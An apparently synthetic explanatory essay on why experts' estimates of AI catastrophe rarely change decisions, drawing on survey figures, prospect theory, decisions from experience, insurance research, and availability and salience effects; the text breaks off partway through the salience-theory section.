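# Why abstract estimates of AI catastrophe seldom change decisions, and how their salience can be raised

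## The estimates, and the steps between a number and a decision

A catastrophic-risk estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes very large-scale harm, up to human extinction, within a stated period. P(doom) is the informal name for one person's probability of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. AI researchers have answered survey questions about such dangers since 2016, and in 2026 staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, gave figures publicly under their own names. Many of the figures are 10% or higher, but the people and governments that hear them have mostly carried on as before.

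In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* (New York Times, September 2026), Sanger and Volz contrasted "maybe a 10 percent chance of the end of civilization" with "almost no substantive response" in Washington. They recalled that in the years after the September 11, 2001 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" required the government to act even on a remote risk if the consequences were grave enough.

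The 10% figure came from Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human intentions and values. Responding to the public resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. That is a different event from the end of civilisation. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "this decade" instead, a deadline about six years earlier. Within days, his figure was circulating with two different outcomes and deadlines. The estimate was his personal view and not Anthropic's, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out, and he added that the risk from today's models is low.

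### What the estimates measure

The most detailed recent figures come from a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. For the risks within their expertise, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on a comparable scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

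Assuming companies and governments add no new safeguards, the average estimated probability of a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With cost-effective safeguards, both fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

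A purely financial loss can meet the definition, so these are not forecasts of mass death. Saeri and colleagues concede that different experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. The study did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, and adding the 18 figures would not give it, because the outcomes are probably correlated. Estimates also depend heavily on how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths got probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

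The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of May and June 2026, shows the same effect within a single panel. Experts estimated the probability of two events by 2050. Their median estimate was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years, the median was 5% if AI progresses rapidly and 1% if it progresses slowly. A $100 billion loss counts as a "catastrophe" in the Delphi study, but it meets the threshold only for the lesser of the Institute's two events.

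AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys researchers who have published in leading machine-learning conferences and journals. Its best-known question concerns the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 wave. AI Impacts collected the next wave in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Across three versions of the question, 26% of respondents gave at least 25%.

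About one in ten of the 19,874 invited addresses produced a response, and researchers at frontier developers are probably under-represented because they now publish less in those venues. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the figures are too high. Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a slightly altered version of the question, and the mean answer was 50.5%.

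Estimates from named individuals come with less explanation of method and often fewer conditions. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he named no period. It also gives a figure attributed to Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which holds only if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his own estimate "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who spoke in 2025 of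 a future that goes "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period and condition | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel (mean), for dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | 2025–2030, no new safeguards | 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues |
| Median expert | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |
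| Median expert | Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2050, rapid AI progress | 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Median AI researcher | Extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | None stated | 10% | Portfolio |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Next ten years | Over 10% | Financial Express |
| Nanda | Extinction | None stated | At least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Irving | Extinction | None stated | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
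| Williams | Extinction | Three years, no regulation or slowdown | 70% (second-hand) | *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% | AP |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from the death of billions with some survivors, and says a probability is uninformative without its period and assumptions. Hubinger gives a 10% chance that everyone dies by about 2036. The Institute's median expert gives only a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity dies, even with fourteen more years for it to happen and assuming rapid progress. Summarizing these estimates as "experts say 5 to 10%" therefore hides a large disagreement.

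*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces a list of estimates with an even wider range, from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. The list was gathered from secondary sources, and the paper warns that the people on it do not all mean the same thing by doom. It is also fair to question how far any of these figures can be trusted. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, said that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable and also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

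### When a number ought to change a decision

To judge whether an estimate "fails to change decisions", we need some idea of how it should have changed them. The usual benchmark is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Saeri and colleagues cite the international risk-management standard ISO 31000, which advises organisations to rank risks by expected loss and spend on prevention in proportion.

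Suppose an AI failure would cost $100 billion, and a $2 billion safeguard would halve its probability. If that probability is 1%, the expected loss is $1 billion. Halving it saves $0.5 billion, so the safeguard is not worth its price. If the probability is 10%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the safeguard saves $5 billion, so it is well worth buying. The safeguard breaks even at 4%, where the expected loss is $4 billion and halving it saves $2 billion. In general, a measure that costs C and cuts the probability of a harm of size H by a fraction r is worth its cost once the probability exceeds C / (r × H).

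By this measure, an estimate has failed to change a decision when the decision-maker accepts a probability above the break-even point but acts as if it were below. Inaction alone does not prove this, because the available measures may cost too much or achieve too little. A $100 million safeguard would be worth its price at either 1% or 10%, so buying it does not show whether the higher estimate influenced the decision.

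If the potential loss is extinction rather than $100 billion, the break-even probability for most affordable measures drops far below 1%. Those measures are then worthwhile whether the true probability is 1% or 10%, though the difference still matters for expensive ones such as a long halt to development. Existing rules for other hazards are also stricter than this arithmetic in one respect, because they cap risk regardless of the cost of compliance. Saeri and colleagues write that under many such frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would count as "intolerable" and probably trigger compulsory safeguards. TechTarget likewise expects that risk estimates this high would bring intensive regulatory scrutiny in most industries.

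### Five steps from number to decision

For an estimate to change what someone does, that person has to notice it, believe it, give it weight against other concerns, find something they can do about it, and keep doing it after news coverage fades. An estimate can fail at any of these steps, and a fix for one step may not help with the next.

Some estimates never reach the people making decisions. The AI Impacts median doubled, but the result stayed in unpublished data for more than eighteen months. Sanger and Volz found that until September 2026, many members of Congress had noticed AI only through voters' dislike of data centres. The remedy at this step is to publish estimates and time their release so that people have them when they decide.

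Other estimates reach people who don't believe them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. In the same report, Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, argues that an attempt to engineer a deadly virus automatically would more likely fail, because the order and conditions of each step have to be right. Repeating the 10% estimate more loudly won't persuade listeners like these, who are asking for a mechanism they can examine or a prediction they can check.

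Some people may believe an estimate but give it little weight in their decisions. This is harder to detect, but the AI Impacts respondents may be an example. Their median probability for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10%. Yet when asked about the next thirty years, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Ranking the two by expected loss would seem to reverse that order. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, because the extinction question had no date and a respondent could expect the disaster after those thirty years. Still, people who state a high probability do not necessarily treat the danger as their main worry. If the problem is that they give the probability too little weight, more evidence for it will not help, and efforts to solve the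 problem would need to address how people compare and feel large harms.

A person can take the danger seriously and still have no way to act on it. In the Delphi study, experts rated AI users and the affected public as highly to extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but only minimally to moderately responsible for addressing them. They placed the main responsibility on governments and on developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues add that a developer that slows down bears the cost itself, while the benefit goes to society at large. Experts also disagree about what should be done. When AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, although 72% wanted more safety research. This step is easier when there is a specific measure to take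 and someone with the authority and the incentive to take it.

Attention then lapses. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on its first survey was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017, and each later wave also drew substantial attention. Sanger and Volz report that earlier efforts in Congress to examine AI's consequences produced little beyond hearings and alarmed statements from both parties. Another burst of publicity would probably fade the same way. Only arrangements that continue without publicity, such as deadlines, budgets and binding rules, address this kind of failure.

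The steps overlap in practice. Someone who thinks nothing can be done about a danger has a motive to stop believing in it, and someone who believes in it but never encounters the subject at work may act no differently from someone who has never heard of it.

### Salience, availability, vividness and affect

Four psychological terms, which people confuse in everyday speech, describe how a danger gains or loses influence over a decision. Salience is how strongly something draws attention at the moment of decision, compared with whatever competes with it. Availability is how easily examples of an event come to mind, which people use to judge how likely the event is. Vividness is how concrete, detailed and emotionally interesting information is. Affect is the quick good or bad feeling that comes with thinking of something.

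A woman who cycles to work and owns a helmet reads a leaflet in spring about one rider's fall, which describes the wet tram rail and the crack in the skull. The leaflet is vivid whether or not anyone is reading it. She judges cycling accidents common because she easily remembers two colleagues who came off their bicycles last winter, which is availability. She feels some pleasure at the thought of riding bareheaded on a warm morning and a faint distaste at the thought of the helmet, which is affect. One November morning she is late, and the helmet is in a cupboard. Nothing in the hallway reminds her of head injuries, so the danger is not salient, even though she read the leaflet. Hanging the helmet on the door handle the night before would have made the danger salient without giving her new information or frightening her.

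Vividness is thus a property of the message and salience a property of the situation, while availability depends on a person's memory and affect on their feelings. The distinction matters for AI risk because a vivid warning may still have changed none of the other three by the time a minister or an engineer has to make a decision.

Survey data can make it hard to tell whether people name a risk as a top concern because it is salient or because they judge it to be important. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th among the experts' top concerns but 20th by severity. All the experts chose their top concerns from the whole list, but only those with the relevant expertise rated each risk's severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may have raised the ranking of some risks outside the experts' own fields. They also acknowledge that the experts may have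 been considering something real that the severity scale left out.

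## Risks that are read about and risks that are lived through

Prospect theory, the best-known theory of how people handle stated risks, predicts that an estimate like Hubinger's would worry people too much. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed it to describe how people actually choose between gambles. In their theory, people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. The weight measures how far the outcome sways the choice, and for small probabilities it is larger than the probability itself. In *Prospect theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky suggested that this overweighting may be part of the appeal of both insurance and gambling.

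### How a stated 10% comes to count as 17%

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed a formula for the weight:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability and g is a number estimated from people's choices. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. If g is below 1, within the range Tversky and Kahneman found, small probabilities get more weight than their stated value and large ones get less. They estimated g by having 25 graduate students make many choices between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median estimate was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

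For a 10% chance of a loss, 0.1^0.69 is 0.204 and 0.9^0.69 is 0.930. Their sum is 1.134, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.200. Dividing 0.204 by 1.200 gives 0.170, so the 10% chance counts as about 17%. The same steps give the other weights below.

| Stated probability of a loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |

The students also overweighted unlikely losses. The median student found a 1% chance of losing $400 about as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the expected loss is only $4. A 10% chance of losing $200 seemed about as bad as losing $23 for certain, although the expected loss is $20.

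If people treated AI risk this way, they would buy more protection than expected loss justifies. In the earlier example, a safeguard halves the probability of an AI failure that would cost $100 billion. At a 10% risk, the safeguard saves $5 billion in expected loss, but with these weights it seems to be worth about $5.9 billion (assuming money losses count in proportion to their size). At a 1% risk, it saves $0.5 billion but seems to be worth about $1.5 billion.

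The 1% row is less certain, because the formula fits well only between 5% and 95%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that very small probabilities may be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". The students were also weighing sums of up to $400, for a flat fee that did not depend on their choices, so their weights may not apply to the end of humanity. But 10% is well inside the range where the formula works. On this evidence, a listener who accepts Hubinger's number can be expected to act as if it were higher.

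### Learning the odds by trial

The students knew the odds because the experimenters had told them. Psychologists call a choice based on stated odds a decision from description. Someone deciding whether to cross a busy street has no list of outcomes and probabilities and has to rely on what happened on earlier crossings. Psychologists call that a decision from experience.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave the same six problems to two groups of students at the Technion in Haifa. One group read the odds on a screen. The other saw two buttons and had to learn the odds by pressing them. Each press drew one outcome at random, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing the button that would pay out for real.

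In one of the problems, which resembles a catastrophe on a small scale, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. All six differences were consistent with people giving rare outcomes too little weight when they learn from experience, though one was not statistically significant.

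Much of this happened because the students sampled so little. The median student pressed 15 times in total, or about seven times per button, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected gambled, compared with only six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

Hertwig and colleagues illustrate the difference with the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents can read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has seizures. Doctors know these figures too, but they also remember many vaccinations with no such reaction. Parents may therefore give the seizures more weight than doctors do, even though neither group is misinformed.

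### Too few draws, or too little weight

The gap between description and experience has replicated well, though at a smaller size. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled 80 data sets and compared some 45,000 choices that 4,400 people made from experience with about 31,000 choices from description. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured it. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and about 7.5 when both options were risky. They found some sign of publication bias, but correcting for it did not change the result.

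The gap could arise because people haven't seen the rare outcome, or because they have seen it and given it too little weight. Barron and Ursino (2013) describe a dispute over this in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Fox and Hadar attributed the gap to sampling error, while others, including Barron, thought that decisions based on experience need a separate theory.

Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of the trials where people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they had never seen at least one of the possible outcomes. But even in trials where people had seen the outcomes at close to their true frequency, the gap remained in five of the six problems the researchers could examine.

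It is much less clear whether the remainder is underweighting. Wulff and colleagues reviewed 32 analyses of probability weighting. Twelve concluded that people who learn from experience underweight rare outcomes, 14 concluded that they overweight them, and the other six found something in between or were inconclusive. So it seems safe to say that people overlook rare events they have not experienced, but the stronger claim that experience makes people discount even the rare events they have encountered is still open.

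Someone who has never seen a rare outcome can misjudge its risk even if they correctly weigh everything they have seen. More draws, even simulated ones, would correct that mistake, but they may help less if the problem is that people underweight rare outcomes.

### When people have both the number and the experience

An AI estimate is a description, and the laboratory evidence suggests that people who read "10%" should overweight it. But people who hear the number now have also used chatbots, perhaps for years, without a catastrophe. That experience may lead them to give the estimate less weight, so the gap could still help explain their response.

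Some experiments come closer to this situation by telling people the odds and then showing them the result of each choice. In one, people repeatedly chose between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to accept the certain loss, as prospect theory predicts. After fewer than five rounds with feedback, they preferred the gamble. They still knew the odds, but a few rounds without a large loss influenced them more.

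If AI risk works the same way, a warning has its greatest effect when people first hear it and loses force with every uneventful month. That is an extrapolation from small stakes. Harmless chatbot sessions are also the wrong sample for judging the risk of catastrophe. Hubinger himself considers the risk from today's models low, so he would expect years of safe use, and they hardly count against his estimate.

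### Twenty quiet years

People learn slowly about rare events, even from the right kind of experience. Suppose a hazard strikes each person with a probability of 1% a year. About 82% of people (0.99^20) will go 20 years without an event, and if they judge only by their own experience, they will put the risk at zero. The other 18% will have seen at least one event, so their experience suggests a risk of 5% a year or more, which is at least five times the true risk.

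A 10% chance of a global catastrophe over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year. If each house had the same yearly risk of fire, about 18% of households would have had a fire after 20 years. The other 82% could talk to them, or at least buy insurance from a company that has counted the fires. A global catastrophe strikes everyone together, so there is about an 82% chance that nobody has seen one after 20 years.

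Twenty uneventful years can rule out a high yearly risk, but they are only weak evidence against a risk of 1% a year. Suppose a woman starts out thinking it equally likely that the risk is 1% a year and that there is no risk. Twenty quiet years were certain if there is no risk, and had a probability of 82% if the risk is 1%. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the 1% risk should drop from 50% to 0.82 / (1 + 0.82), which is 45%. A risk of 10% a year would leave only a 12% chance of 20 quiet years, so a record that long would be fairly good evidence against it.

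Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, sought to explain why global warming did not frighten most people. She argues that worry drives people to take precautions, and that personal experience of harm produces worry much more effectively than statistics do. Because people give recent events the most weight, they worry too little about a rare hazard most of the time and too much just after it occurs. Serious, noticeable harm from warming was still rare in many regions, so even farmers and fishermen might not get enough feedback from the weather to feel alarmed. Climate scientists were more worried, which she attributes partly to some having seen the changes in the Arctic or on Pacific islands, and partly to training that leads them to rely more on data and models.

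Some of this applies to AI. People who work with the most capable models see things that the public only reads about, which may be one reason some of them are more alarmed. It can't be the whole explanation, because Khlaaf and Xing also know the technology closely and are not persuaded. Weber (2010) later added in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* that low trust makes it harder to communicate scientific descriptions to the public. A similar problem arises when listeners doubt that anyone can calculate a probability of doom.

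The analogy with warming does not hold for extinction. People who ignored the statistics on warming can learn from the heatwaves and floods it causes along the way, but extinction leaves no survivors to learn from it. No burst of concern follows, as it does after other disasters, and nobody in the 18% is left to warn the rest. People looking back over the human record will find no extinction in it, whether the yearly risk has been 1% or one in a million. Even the small reassurance from the calculation above may not apply here, since only survivors can do the sum.

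Nearly everyone would survive some AI catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought a disaster of this far smaller kind more likely than not by 2050. People may well get some experience of AI disasters, then, but not of the worst one. Near misses are ambiguous evidence, because people can interpret them as a warning or as proof that the system is safe.

### Treating a small risk as no risk

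Another explanation for inaction, which does not depend on experience, is that many people may treat a small risk as zero until it passes some threshold.

The idea comes from research on insurance. In the 1970s, a project under Howard Kunreuther interviewed 2,000 homeowners in American flood areas and 1,000 in earthquake areas, because people seemed strangely reluctant to insure against natural disasters. As part of this work, *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) reported a series of laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Standard economic theory predicts the opposite, because it holds that insurance is most useful against losses too large to bear.

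Slovic and colleagues discuss two explanations for why people decline to insure against unlikely but large losses. One is that people refuse to protect themselves against a risk whose probability is below some threshold. The other is that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so a loss of $10,000 feels less than a hundred times as bad as a loss of $100, and paying a sure premium to avoid it looks like a poor deal. These explanations imply different responses to new information. If there is a threshold, raising an estimate from 0.1% to 0.5% may have no effect, while a further small rise could lead people to protect themselves. If each further dollar hurts less, demand for protection should grow gradually with the probability.

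Other researchers later re-examined the finding. Michael Theil, an insurance researcher in Vienna, studied the effect of stating the probabilities in different ways and reported contrasting results.

It also seems to contradict prospect theory, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities of loss. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, suggest a way to reconcile the two. When they had people bid for insurance against unlikely losses, the bids fell into two clusters, one at or near zero and the other far above the expected loss.

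An average can hide large differences in how people weigh a risk. If six out of ten people ignore a 1% risk and the other four treat it as 10%, their average weight is 4%. That matches the formula, but none of them weighs the risk at 4%. Public reactions to AI risk look somewhat like this, with a few people rearranging their careers around it and many others not thinking about it at all. A survey that reports only the average level of concern would not show this split.

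Taken at face value, a threshold probably cannot explain inaction at 10%. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the median student slightly overweighted a 10% chance of loss, and the insurance studies found that people neglected low probabilities, not moderate ones. If there is a threshold, it should be well below 10% for most people.

But people often act on a different number from the one they hear. If experts put the risk at 10%, a minister who thinks there is a one in ten chance that their estimate is sound, and otherwise sees no danger, is left with a probability of 1%. People may also divide the risk by time, because few decisions about AI cover a whole decade. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, 0.02% a week and roughly 1 in 35,000 a day. An engineer deciding whether to ship a model this week may consider only the 0.02%.

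*Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, a 1978 paper by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, attributes drivers' reluctance to buckle up partly to their habit of thinking about one trip at a time. The chance of death or injury on any single trip may be too low to concern anyone, even when the risk over a lifetime of driving is not. Restating a yearly AI risk as the risk over a longer period would counter the same habit.

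The AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave the 10% estimate themselves, so distrust of experts can't explain why they worried more about false information. Dividing the risk over time could partly explain this. A better test would be to ask people for their own probability over the period their next decision covers, then see whether those above some level act differently from those below it. Without such data, it is plausible that people dismiss a 1% risk because it falls below a threshold, but this explains their response to a 10% risk only if they have already discounted the number.

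### What a lived disaster changes, and for how long

Laboratory losses are small and brief, so it helps to look at people who have lived through real disasters. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance in communities across the United States. The number of policies jumped in the year after a large flood, then declined steadily to its earlier level, even though the danger remained. Residents could look up the risk both before and after the flood.

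Gallagher also looked at communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with places that had. Insurance rose there too, at about a third of the rate. Seeing a flood in the local news evidently affects people's decisions, but much less than having their own town flood. In his analysis, the pattern fits people who update their beliefs sensibly after each flood but have forgotten the earlier ones or never knew about them.

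Financial losses seem to affect decisions for longer. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to compare people who had lived through different stock market returns. After accounting for age, household characteristics and the year of the survey, they found that people who had lived through poor returns reported less willingness to take financial risks and were less likely to own shares. Those who did own shares put less of their money into them. Everyone in a given year could read the same history of returns, but people differed in which part of it they had lived through.

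Here too, recent returns had a stronger effect than earlier ones, especially on younger people, presumably because they had fewer earlier years to weigh against the recent ones. Everyone has little experience with advanced AI, so a first serious accident could change behaviour a great deal, even among people who had known the estimates for years without acting on them. If floods are any guide, the change would be weaker among people who only saw the accident on the news, and much of it would fade.

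## What comes to mind when a decision is made

After a flood, homeowners can judge the danger of another from memory. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so an official estimating how likely one is has to rely on smaller accidents that seem similar or on a scenario she imagines. Either way, her estimate will depend partly on what comes to mind easily.

### Recall as a measure of frequency

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) introduced the term "availability heuristic" for judging frequency by ease of recall, and explored the habit in ten studies. In one of its examples, a person estimates the divorce rate in her community by how easily she recalls divorces among her acquaintances. This often works, because people generally recall frequent events more easily than rare ones. It misleads when examples are easy to recall for some other reason, such as fame or drama.

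People are good at sensing how much they could recall. Tversky and Kahneman gave 28 people seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the estimates correlated 0.93 with the numbers people actually named.

To separate ease of recall from frequency, researchers played recorded lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Some listeners wrote down the names they could remember, averaging 12.3 famous ones and 8.4 less famous ones. Others judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 out of 99 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

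Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with letters is weaker evidence. They asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of a word, and 105 chose the first position for most of the letters. All five are more common in third position, but it is easier to think of words that start with a given letter. However, these five were picked from only eight consonants that are more common in third position. Someone who believed that consonants are generally more common in first position than in third would be right about most consonants and wrong about these five, without relying on ease of recall.

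People make similar mistakes about real dangers. *Availability*, an essay on the heuristic from Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study of how people judge causes of death. People thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought murder was more common than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. An obvious explanation is that people hear more about murders.

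Availability might also explain why the AI Impacts respondents worried more about false information than about powerful AI with badly set goals. They could all recall fake images and articles, but not a powerful AI system taking control. They may also have had good reasons for that order, such as being more certain that false information would cause harm.

### Is it the ease or the number of examples?

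People who recall examples easily usually recall many of them, so the 1973 studies can't show whether they rely on the ease or the number. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated the two by asking some people to recall six occasions on which they had behaved assertively, which is easy, and others to recall twelve, which is hard. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six, the opposite of what we would expect if people went by the number of examples. People who had struggled to recall twelve examples of *unassertive* behaviour even rated themselves as more assertive than people who had struggled to recall twelve assertive ones.

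In a further experiment, participants could blame distracting music for the difficulty of recalling examples. The effect then reversed, and those who recalled twelve examples rated themselves as more assertive than those who recalled six. So people seem to treat difficulty as information, unless they have another explanation for it.

*The availability heuristic revisited* describes a direct test in which participants estimated how often something happens, instead of rating their own assertiveness. As the heuristic predicts, they gave the lowest estimates when they believed that something irrelevant in the situation was helping them remember, and the highest when they believed it was getting in their way. But the experiment had only 28 students. Psychologists have since run many experiments on ease of recall, though according to Replication Index, a blog critical of weak evidence in psychology,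 some of Schwarz's published results would probably be hard to reproduce.

If the effect holds for AI risk, the way people prepare officials to think about it could backfire. If advisers ask a minister for two ways AI could cause a catastrophe, he will probably think of them quickly. If they ask for ten, he may get stuck at four and conclude that the danger is remote, even though he has thought of twice as many. Nobody seems to have tried this with ministers, but it would be easy to test.

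### Dangers that people can only imagine

Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that when an event is so unusual that past cases seem irrelevant, people try to construct a scenario leading to it from the present. The event seems likely if several scenarios or a single compelling one come to mind, and nearly impossible if none does. They presented this part of their paper as speculation and had no experiment to support it. Their example was a film about an accidental nuclear war, which makes such a war seem more likely to people who have just watched it.

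They also thought that people imagine only the simplest scenarios, in which few things change at once, and that one compelling scenario can keep others from coming to mind. They cited a 1962 study of flood plains by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that managers treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. Kates thought floods were hard to control largely because people couldn't imagine one unlike any that had already happened.

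Later experiments support part of this. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In another experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but did not change their predictions of the team's record. Students who also had to explain the imagined event gave the same answers as those who only imagined it, so imagining the event was apparently enough to change expectations.

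Imagining an outcome can also influence behaviour. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published as an article in 1985) describes an earlier study in which homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

Elections, football seasons and television are easy to picture. Sherman and colleagues studied what happens when people find something hard to imagine. As their title indicates, imagining a disease can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture. This is the ease-of-recall effect applied to imagining the future rather than remembering the past. Asking people to imagine an AI catastrophe to make it seem real is therefore risky, because those who can picture it only vaguely may end up less worried than if they had never tried.

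The weight people give to an unlikely event also depends on how easily they can imagine it. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors considered a defendant's claim that his DNA matched the sample from the crime only by coincidence. They seemed to give the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found, across thirteen experiments, that people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each pathway leading to it. Each pathway is less probable than the outcome, and the small numbers apparently lower people's overall estimate. If a report divides a 10% chance of catastrophe into five routes of 2% each, readers may remember the 2%. Describing the routes in words, without probabilities, might make a catastrophe easier to imagine and so more believable, but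 these experiments do not settle that.

Many people probably think first of a film about killer robots when they imagine an AI catastrophe. If they find the film silly, they may dismiss the whole danger. It may also keep them from thinking of duller possibilities, such as an AI system helping someone make a weapon. Still, failing to find a plausible scenario is sometimes good evidence. Eric Xing's doubts about automated virus engineering concern particular steps, so they are better evidence against that route than a listener's trouble picturing it.

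### How contrast changes the weight of a probability

Availability affects how likely a danger seems. Attention can also change how much weight people give to a probability they have already accepted. *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2012) gives a mathematical account of this. It defines "salience" more narrowly than everyday usage does. A possible state of the world is salient if the options on offer would lead to sharply different payoffs in it.

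Suppose a person has two options, which pay x and y in some state. The salience of that state is

|x − y| / (|x| + |y| + t)

where t is a small positive number. The top of the fraction is the difference between the payoffs. The bottom makes the same difference count for less when the amounts are large, so $0 against $100 stands out more than $1,000 against $1,100.

The person then ranks the states, with 1 for the most salient, 2 for the next, and so on. She multiplies the probability of each state by d raised to the power of its rank, where d is a discount factor of at most 1, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If d is 1, she weights every state by its true probability. The lower d is, the more weight she gives to the most salient states.

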